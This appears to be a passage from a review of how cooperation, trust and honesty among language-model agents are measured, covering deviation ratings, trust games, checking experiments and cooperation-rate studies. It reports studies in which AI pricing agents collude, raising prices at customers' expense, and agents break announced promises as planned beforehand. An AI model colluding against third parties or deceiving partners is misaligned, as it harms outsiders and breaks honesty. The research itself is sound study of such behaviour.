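Deviation ratings tackle the problem of duplicate players. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, treat the choice of a model as a game in itself. Each player picks a model from the list, and the payoffs are the average results of the matches between the chosen models. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of models from some probability distribution σ. For each model, you can calculate what a player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always using that model:

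deviation gain of model m = Σ σ(a) × [payoff if the player uses m − payoff in combination a],

where the sum runs over all combinations a and the other players keep the models they have in a. If no model has a positive deviation gain for any player, σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept than Nash equilibrium. There are usually many of these. The algorithm looks for the σ that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the models that reach this maximum, and repeats the procedure for the rest. The best possible rating is 0, and lower ratings mean that switching to the model would cost more.

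In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. At that equilibrium, defecting keeps a player's payoff at 1 and so has a rating of 0, while cooperating lowers the payoff to 0 and so has a rating of −1. Adding more copies of either strategy does not change either rating, a property that Marris and colleagues call clone invariance. This is useful for rating lists of language models, which may include several that are nearly identical.

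The ratings are also offset invariant, which means they don't change if you add to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others choose. But the benefit of cooperation lies in that amount. If your cooperation gave your partner 200 points instead of 2, cooperating would still have a rating of −1. In the stag hunt, stag and hare both have a rating of −0.5, although two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. Deviation ratings measure how good a choice is for the player who makes it, not how cooperative it is.

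Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a worse fit. After each match, the winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. The difference between two ratings gives the probability of winning. Marris and colleagues point out that Elo is defined only for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. To use it for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, somebody first has to define a win. If winning means scoring more than your partner, always defect never loses a match and tit for tat never wins one. The 12–9 win of always defect over tit for tat then counts for more than the 20–20 draw between two tit-for-tat players.

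Elo also fails when the players' interests coincide completely. In one game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), pairs of models tried to arrive at the same word. Both players always received the same score, so every match was a draw and the ratings couldn't distinguish the models. The researchers dropped the game from their ratings.

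### The quantal response parameter λ

All these numbers describe what an agent did or earned. The parameter λ describes how closely its choices follow its payoffs. In a logit quantal response, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) ÷ Σ e^(λU(b)),

where U is the expected payoff of an action and the sum runs over all available actions b. As *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) explains, λ = 0 means choosing at random, and as λ grows towards infinity the agent always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Researchers find the value of λ that makes the observed choices most likely. (The letter has other uses. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment λ is the number by which they multiply the payoffs, and in that of Mammadli and colleagues it is the weight given to running costs.)

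In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so the probability of cooperating is 1 ÷ (1 + e^λ). If an agent cooperates 20% of the time, e^λ is 4 and λ is about 1.39. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten and the agent still cooperates 20% of the time, λ falls to 0.139. By this measure the agent seems ten times less rational, even though its behaviour is the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore also report λ multiplied by the average difference between the best and worst available payoffs, which gives 1.39 in both games.

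Even after rescaling, λ depends on the temperature setting. If a model picks its move directly with odds of 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 2 to 1 at a temperature of 2, and λ falls by half. The behavior that a given λ predicts also depends on what the researcher assumes about beliefs. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a response to a fixed belief about the partner from a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's belief matches the other's actual choice probabilities. In the stag hunt, an agent with λ = 1 that believes its partner will hunt the stag 70% of the time hunts the stag about 60% of the time. In the equilibrium with the same λ, both players hunt it 50% of the time.

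The biggest drawback of λ for studying cooperation is that it treats every departure from self-interest as noise. An agent that cooperates 80% of the time in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not choosing at random, but since λ can't be negative, the best fit is λ = 0, the value for random choice. In a repeated game, the researcher also has to include the value of future cooperation in U. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a rule of thumb for this. In their audit, which revised values they had published earlier, they warn against reading λ as a measure of rationality.

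### When outsiders pay

None of these measures includes effects on people outside the game. In the original story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the suspects benefit when they cooperate by staying silent, but the people they robbed might object to that outcome. Mammadli and colleagues describe models as cooperative in a game where two firms decide how much to produce. Firms in this game cooperate by producing less, which raises prices for their customers.

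Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) show in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* how this can happen without anyone asking for it. They had two GPT-4 agents set the prices of two competing firms for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should collude or avoid competing. The setup is mostly an ordinary repeated social dilemma, in which both firms do well if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other.

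The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit was important, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single period) with both prompts. With the prompt that stressed profit, the firms' combined profits came close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

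The agents behaved much like conditional cooperators. They tended to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices, and the reaction faded over several periods. To test whether fear of a price war influenced their pricing, the researchers reset matches to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such plans affect prices, but it doesn't establish that the agents saw themselves as colluding.

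The experiment's demand formula and costs let us calculate the damage at full monopoly prices. Each product costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Raising prices from the competitive to the monopoly level increases the firms' combined profit from about 45 to 67 per period, but reduces the customers' benefit (the most they would have paid, minus what they did pay) from about 72 to 33. The customers lose about 39, while the firms gain only about 23. Normalised welfare calculated from the two agents' profits, with competition as mutual defection and monopoly pricing as mutual cooperation, therefore rises from 0 to 1, even though total welfare including the customers falls by about 14%.

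## How can trust between AI agents be measured?

To measure trust, researchers need a choice in which an agent gives something up and benefits only if its partner proves reliable. The cooperation rate alone isn't enough, because an agent that cooperates in every round has a rate of 100% whether or not it trusts its partner.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, studied people making such a choice. Two strangers, a sender and a receiver, start with $10 each. The sender gives up any amount x, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much, y, to send back. They end up with

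- sender: 10 − x + y
- receiver: 10 + 3x − y

A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing. Both then keep their $10, although each could have had $20 if the sender had sent everything and the receiver had returned $20. The players were anonymous and met only once, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment could encourage cooperation. Even so, 30 of the 32 senders sent something, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021).

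The amount sent measures behavioural trust. The share returned, r = y/3x, measures the receiver's trustworthiness. A model can score high on one and low on the other, so researchers have to test it in both roles.

Sending is profitable only if r is above one third. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that senders lost money on average in Berg and colleagues' study and in many later ones. People may therefore send money out of generosity or a taste for gambling, and not because they expect a profit. Two changes to the game help separate these motives. In the dictator game, the receiver can't return anything, so whatever the sender gives can't be motivated by trust. In another version, a random device decides how much comes back, which keeps the risk but removes the partner's choice.

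Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used both controls on language models. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents that described the users of AI chatbots either as helping others or as exploiting them. In a separate request, they asked each copy how much it expected back if it sent the full $10. Both kinds of copy expected about $15 from a chatbot user with a record of ten generous exchanges. But the copies that had read about exploitative users trusted this partner less, sending only $3.70 while the others sent about $8.60.

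After a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the copies trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the distrust is aimed at people. That may be right, but $7.19 is a lot to send to a device that has returned very little. Any money the device didn't return went to another participant, so the large transfer may reflect generosity or a misreading of the record. With a second model, OLMo 3.1, the difference was smaller ($1.50 to a person and $3.50 to a device).

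### What a model expects before it has any evidence

A model's estimate of how much a receiver will return depends partly on the examples in the prompt. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a way to remove the examples' influence and recover the model's prior, which is its estimate before it sees any evidence.

The model first predicts what fraction the next receiver will return, based on five past exchanges in which senders sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. A program then generates five new exchanges, using the model's prediction as the chance that each dollar comes back. The model predicts again from these new exchanges alone, and so on for 30 steps.

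For example, suppose the model's prior is a return of 40%, with the same weight as observations of receivers handling $25. The five receivers in the prompt handle $75 in total, so the prior makes up a quarter of the next prediction and the examples three quarters. If the first examples show returns of 90%, the prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.9, or 77.5%. The following prediction is about 68% on average, and the tenth is about 43%, because the prior is added again at every step while the influence of the original examples shrinks.

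Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains for each of 20 models, starting from returns between 10% and 90%. The collected predictions have the same average as the prior, but they have the same spread only if each answer is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model gives its best guess every time, the spread is too narrow.

People return 37.2% on average, according to the survey of human experiments that Yan and colleagues used for comparison. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, and GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. Yan and colleagues prompted the models to imagine that they were economists studying "Player A" and "Player B", so the predictions are about participants in an experiment and may not carry over to AI partners. The models also had no money at risk. GPT-4.1's prior predicted the model's own returns as the receiver slightly better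 than the human prior did, with a typical error of 0.119 compared with 0.127.

Models can also form expectations about other AI agents from their track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. But models may not act on what they learn about others. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had three chatbots play trust games in the winter of 2023–24. The chatbots' opening transfers resembled those of people, but their responses to the other player's moves looked random.

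### Paying to check a partner

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how often agents pay to check each other's work. Four agents are locked in a room and need a four-part password to escape. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own. It can see who has endorsed an answer to the other puzzles, but not the answer itself.

Each agent starts with four coins. In every round it can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape and keep their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random, so the agents can't wait forever.

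A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a scripted partner, and Chen decides in which games its answer is wrong. Nobody tells the other agents about D's mistakes, so they have to infer them from a volunteer's death or from two conflicting answers to D's puzzle.

Some models check a lot whoever their partners are, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself. Both versions reason normally within a game, but only the normal one carries a written summary from game to game. If the normal version checks less than the memoryless one when D is always right, Chen counts the difference as trust.

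| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in game 1 only | D's share of checks, no memory | D's share after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
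| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the four larger models cut their checks by about 60 to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at D. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, much as they did without memory.

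The shares are easier to interpret together with the totals. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked D about 0.2 times per game (7% of 2.80). After the failure it checked D about 0.56 times, so it trusted D less than it would a stranger. Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 1.2 checks of D to about 0.5, so it still trusted D more than it would a stranger, despite the failure.

Trust can also break after it has formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed. Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

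Chen also compared two consecutive failures by D (games 1 and 2) with two failures further apart (games 1 and 5). Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at D after the consecutive failures, but only 24% after the scattered ones. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was nearly the same in both cases, so the difference was in whom the models suspected. Chen's explanation is that the agents remember their history as a short story, and only consecutive failures make a simple one ("D is unreliable").

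This is plausible, but Chen didn't test it by examining or editing the summaries. The averages also favour the result slightly, because those for scattered failures include three games before the second failure. When the two consecutive failures came in games 4 and 5, D's share for Opus was only 27% over the whole run, though that average includes the three games before the first failure.

The samples are small. Chen ran five series of games per model with a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures. The falls for the four larger models are statistically significant by Chen's calculations, but error margins estimated from five runs tend to be too narrow. For GPT-5.4 mini, Chen calls the fall significant in the main text but not significant in the appendix.

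### Does less checking mean more trust?

Chen argues that less checking reflects trust, because the agents can't know D's answer without checking, and because how much they check depends on D's record. An agent that had merely learned to save coins would check less whether or not D had failed. This argument works for three of the four larger models but not for Sonnet, which made 2.20 checks per game when D had a perfect record and 2.19 when D had failed once.

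A bigger problem is that most of the fall has little to do with D. GPT-5.1's checks fell by 2.38 per game, but its checks of D fell only from about 0.20 to 0.06. The rest of the fall was in checks of A, B and C, which are copies of the same model. The agents may have come to trust the whole team, or they may have settled on a routine in which somebody volunteers in the first round and the game ends before anyone has time to check. Volunteering an unchecked password also relies on the team, so the routine involves some trust, but not trust in D, the one partner whose reliability Chen controlled.

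Whether an agent should check also depends on the price of checking. Suppose an agent has four coins and is sure of every part of the password except D's. If it volunteers at once, it keeps all four coins with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance that D is wrong. If it checks first, it keeps three (ignoring the danger of waiting another round), so checking is better only if p is above 25%. An agent that puts p at 20% and one that puts it at 1% should both skip the check, although the second trusts D much more.

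Models also test partners when they would do better not to. Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios for *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, with stated probabilities and costs so that they could calculate the best decision at every step. In 32 of these scenarios, the agent could buy a test of a partner before starting work, but the best decision was not to. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved the next decision.

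Sonnet 5 was not simply suspicious, though. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move was to accept a slightly worse immediate result to learn how reliable a partner was by working with it, and Sonnet 5 made that move once. Chu and Huang conclude that how often an agent checks is a poor measure of how well its trust fits the evidence. The memoryless comparison corrects for a constant habit of checking too much, but not for poor judgement about when a check is useful.

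Even if the measure is right, less checking isn't always better. GPT-5.1 scored highest and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest in all six of Chen's conditions. In the conditions where D sometimes failed, 99% of the Flash agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered. But Chen's rules penalize hesitation heavily and D was right in most games, so caution would look better with a less trustworthy partner.

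### Promises and deeds

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents announce with what they do. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces a move to the group, and then chooses its actual move. Groups of five played ten rounds, with 20 repeats, so when all five agents ran on the same model, each combination of model and game produced 1,000 moves.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The six games included a public goods game and a fishing game in which the lake collapses if the group takes too much. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. In the El Farol game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses, and in the weakest-link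 game, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

Shi and colleagues calculate two rates:

- promise-breaking = moves that differ from the announcement ÷ all moves
- premeditation = broken announcements that already differed from the private plan ÷ all broken announcements

GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma broke about 292 of its 1,000 announcements, but only about 13 of these breaches were in the plan. In the diner's dilemma it broke 96.7%, and nearly all were planned. (In games with more than two moves, an agent can also do a third thing that matches neither its plan nor its announcement. The researchers say they don't count this as premeditated, although their published formula would.)

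No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the weakest-link game but broke 61.9% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma. All agents had instructions to maximise their own outcome, which encourages empty promises. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may suggest that the two can differ. The models wrote these plans on request, so a high premeditation rate shows that the breaches were written in the plans beforehand, but not what caused them.

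The rate of broken promises is informative only alongside the payoffs, because a broken promise can also be harmless. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents broke about 98% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, nearly the maximum for a group that cooperates. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements at almost the same rate, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

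To measure exploitation, Shi and colleagues put one agent among four agents of another model and compared their earnings. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent earned 0.82 points per round among GPT-5.2 agents, while the others earned 2.37. Among Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements.

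The agents also rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5 after every round. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they always ordered the expensive meal. At first they announced the cheap one, but within a few rounds they truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 as they became predictable to each other, but they didn't become any more cooperative, and their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

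### Trust scores in repeated negotiation

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from knowing whom to trust. In its framework, TASMAN, five agents negotiate over a project such as a drone delivery service. A deal needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail, but there is always a deal acceptable to the other four. The group plays 20 games, and each agent carries over only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others.

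One way to calculate the scores is the beta reputation rule, which is older than language models. After each game, the model counts what each partner did that was reliable (such as keeping a commitment) or unreliable (such as rejecting a deal it had endorsed). The program rescales the two counts so that they add up to 1, multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9, and adds the new evidence. Then

trust = (positive evidence + 1) ÷ (positive evidence + negative evidence + 2).

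With no evidence, trust is 1/2. Suppose a partner does three reliable things and one unreliable thing in the first game. This counts as 0.75 positive evidence and 0.25 negative evidence, and trust rises to 1.75 ÷ 3, or 0.58. In the second game, the partner does two unreliable things and nothing reliable. The old evidence shrinks by 10%, to 0.675 and 0.225, the new game adds 1 to the negative evidence, and trust drops to 1.675 ÷ 3.9, or 0.43. Because old evidence fades, total evidence never reaches 10, so trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

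The rule also gives a benchmark for Chen's result about consecutive failures. If each game counts as one piece of evidence, trust in D after eleven games would be about 0.80 with failures in games 1 and 2, and 0.79 with failures in games 1 and 5. The scattered failures lower trust slightly more because one of them is more recent. In the two Claude models, however, the consecutive failures lowered trust more.

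In the main TASMAN experiment, agents that used this rule gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5 to 95.4% of assessments. Honest agents ended at 0.75 to 0.80, but the saboteur ended at 0.42 to 0.51, close to every agent's starting score, because the models reported little negative evidence about it.

Better knowledge didn't automatically lead to more deals. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the other models reached agreement almost every time or accepted deals below their own minimum. Simply showing these two models their trust scores never raised agreement significantly. The clearest results come from Grok in a second set of games, with scores from the beta rule:

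| What the agents received | Games ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 35.5% |
| Advice on using scores, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Advice, with the scores from the "trust scores only" games | 66.0% |

The scores in the second and last rows are the same, so the difference of 30.5 percentage points comes from the advice on how to use them. The researchers call such a difference the trust–agreement gap. The measured gap is a minimum, since better advice might help more. The advice helped much less when the scores were uninformative. In the main experiment, however, Grok's gap was only 3.5 points and could be due to chance. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when each model chose its own criteria, but advice made little difference to how often Gemini reached a deal.

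Many negotiations failed by one vote. In these, an honest agent proposed a deal that all four honest agents could accept, but the saboteur rejected it, and so did one honest agent that was holding out for more. That agent usually ranked the saboteur last, but it recognised in its reasoning that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive in only 0.8% of these cases. Some of the holdouts had instructions to bargain hard and turn down acceptable offers early on, so part of the failure comes from the role the researchers gave them.

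## Do AI agents cooperate when nothing is done to encourage it?

Some language models cooperate almost every time without any encouragement, and others almost never do. The same model's cooperation rate can also differ widely between experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in one study and in about 8% of its moves in another study's repeated games, although neither study gave it a goal.

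### GPT-4 and other early models

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reported on games between GPT-4 and four other models from 2023 or earlier. Each game had two players, two actions and ten rounds, and the models were told this. The payoffs in the main Prisoner's Dilemma were 10, 8, 5 and 0.

The models differed widely in how often they cooperated. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round, even with a partner that always defected. Claude 2 defected in at least eight of the ten rounds against every partner. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated and with a copy of itself. But when a scripted partner defected only in round one, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the remaining nine, as the grim trigger strategy would.

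Refusing to forgive earned GPT-4 90 points, whereas forgiving the partner at once would have earned it 72. GPT-4 still rarely forgave when the researchers changed the option labels, the units and the story. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish, but "selfish" fits less well. GPT-4 cooperated with the constant cooperator even in the last round, when a selfish player would have defected because nobody could retaliate.

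They also report that GPT-4 did well in Prisoner's Dilemma games, meaning that it earned a high score for itself. The score is a model's points divided by what it would have earned if both players had always acted in its favour. In the game above, mutual cooperation scores 80% and exploiting a constant cooperator scores 100%.

GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but have different favourites. If their choices match, the player who prefers that choice gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns, so the researchers programmed a partner that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and matched the partner in half the rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points and the partner 35. Taking turns would have given each of them 85. GPT-4 could predict the partner's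 moves but didn't adjust its own to match.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they need to make different choices. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide whether to draw on a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Agents choosing at random, with the right probability, would overload it in 26 to 31% of rounds. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson suspect agents that reason alike tend to act at the same time. However, many of the agents had assigned personalities, and the groups differed in more than model size.

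Other early models cooperated more than people did. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects studies that compare models with human players. In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas run by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than the typical person, but Llama 3 cooperated less.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared them with their non-reasoning counterparts in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players start with 100 points and either keep them or give them to the partner, who receives double. Each player ends with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with 0 and the partner with 300. Each model played 100 times.

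| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Ordinary: cooperated | Reasoning: cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100% | 96% |

The two largest drops come from pairs of separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. For Claude, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and cooperation differed by only four percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning.

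Another test with GPT-4o provides better evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation. In a one-shot public goods game, the model contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to write out 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. In one example, the last step the model listed was to make sure that it served its self-interest, a goal the prompt hadn't mentioned. Writing out steps may therefore make GPT-4o more likely to treat the game as a textbook exercise.

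Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups made up only of o1 contributed about 20% of the time. Groups with two copies of each model started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. GPT-4o's contributions fell over time by more than o1's rose.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a longer public goods game. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds, and their contributions grew by 60% before they shared them equally. Every round, each agent also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option.

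The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is evidence against the title's suggestion that reasoning lowers contributions. The o1-preview figure and o3-mini's figure at high each come from a single run, so both are uncertain.

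DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens in this public goods game, although it had kept its points in 97 of Li and Shirado's 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas. Agents in the public goods game might be rewarded and had later rounds to consider, so their contributions were not necessarily generous.

### What the instructions change

Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning also defect in one-shot games. This seems to contradict the 2025 results, but the experiments differed in several ways.

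| Study | Game | Goal in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Prisoner's Dilemma, played once | None | 0 to 100% cooperation, depending on the model |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Public goods, 15 rounds, with rewards and punishments | None | Models contributed 27 to 94% of their tokens |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Four social dilemmas, played once each | Maximise your own points | Recent models almost always defected |
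| Affonso | Mostly ten-round social dilemmas | None | 1.5 to 71.5% cooperation, depending on the model |

The instructions changed along with the models, so the 2026 result can't show that models have become less disposed to cooperate since 2025. But the instructions don't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o received the same ones and cooperated more than the newer models.

### Do models from the same developer behave alike?

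The 25 models Affonso tested had similar scores in coordination games, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Affonso, which company developed a model is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso calls the resulting profiles "strategic personalities" and says that developers' training methods shape them.

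| Developer | Models tested | Range of cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3–71.5% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5–53.7% |
| Google | 6 | 8.3–56.8% |

These ranges are wide and overlap. The only tight cluster is Anthropic's four larger models, at 69.0 to 71.5%, which are closely related versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Anthropic's two smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time. The other five models come from four developers, three of which have only one model in the study. One model can't show how much a developer's models vary, so these three make the developer look like a better predictor of cooperation than it is.

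Affonso also scored how similar the models' written reasoning was in wording. A score near 1 means a model's texts are much closer to those of its developer's other models than to those of other developers' models, and a negative score means they are closer to another developer's. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, but every OpenAI model had a negative score. With Anthropic left out, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different ones. The evidence supports a common profile for Anthropic's larger models, but not a general rule that models from the same developer are alike.

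The profiles also change between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. By the paper's figures, a company switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the defection rate rise from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often.

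Affonso also sorts the models by how they respond to their partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, and Affonso calls it a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Pro, whose rates were 77.5% and 2.8%, counts as a grudge-holder because it forgives less, but GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator with a forgiveness rate of only 1.5%. The difference between these two types is too small to mean much, especially with so few matches per frontier model. GPT-5 Nano differs from both much more clearly, since it cooperated about 2% of the time or less whatever its partner did.

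Two models cooperated often in one study but rarely in another, so their cooperation may not reflect a lasting disposition. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas, but in at most 18.5% of cases in any round of Affonso's games. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where it contributed 94% of its tokens. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22.2% after a defection. The way the choice was described may explain the difference. Li and Shirado's cooperative option is to "give" points to a partner, while Affonso's prompt lists payoffs for two arbitrary letters. The payoffs, partners and number of rounds also differed, so the cause remains unknown.

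### Groups that resemble people

People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. This rate is roughly in the middle of the range for language models. Across 15 studies, Teo sees a consistent pattern of models being fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to the Nash equilibrium. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating more takes a player further from the equilibrium, so almost any result would fit this pattern.

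A model that cooperates as often as people do on average may still behave differently from them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats a large human experiment with language models. About 600 players are placed in a network, and in each round every player chooses either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. For each neighbour, a player earns 7 points if both cooperate, 10 if the player defects and the neighbour cooperates, and 0 otherwise. Players then see what their neighbours chose and earned.

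Each individual had four neighbours in a regular grid or between 2 and 16 in an uneven network. In some runs the connections stayed fixed, and in others the researchers reshuffled them every round. The table gives the average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
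| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, and cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both populations. Part of this agreement comes from how the model was chosen. The researchers tried nine models on the fixed grid and continued with Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one. The other eight produced very different levels of cooperation.

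The match is weaker at the individual level, because people varied a lot while most of the Llama agents behaved similarly. The researchers also simulated players who all cooperated with the same probability, set to the human average. On the fixed uneven network and the reshuffled grid, these simulated players came closer to the human spread than the Llama agents did, though they had the advantage of starting with the correct average.

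The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People cooperated more when more of their neighbours had just cooperated. Llama agents often reacted more strongly than people, but on the fixed grid, agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

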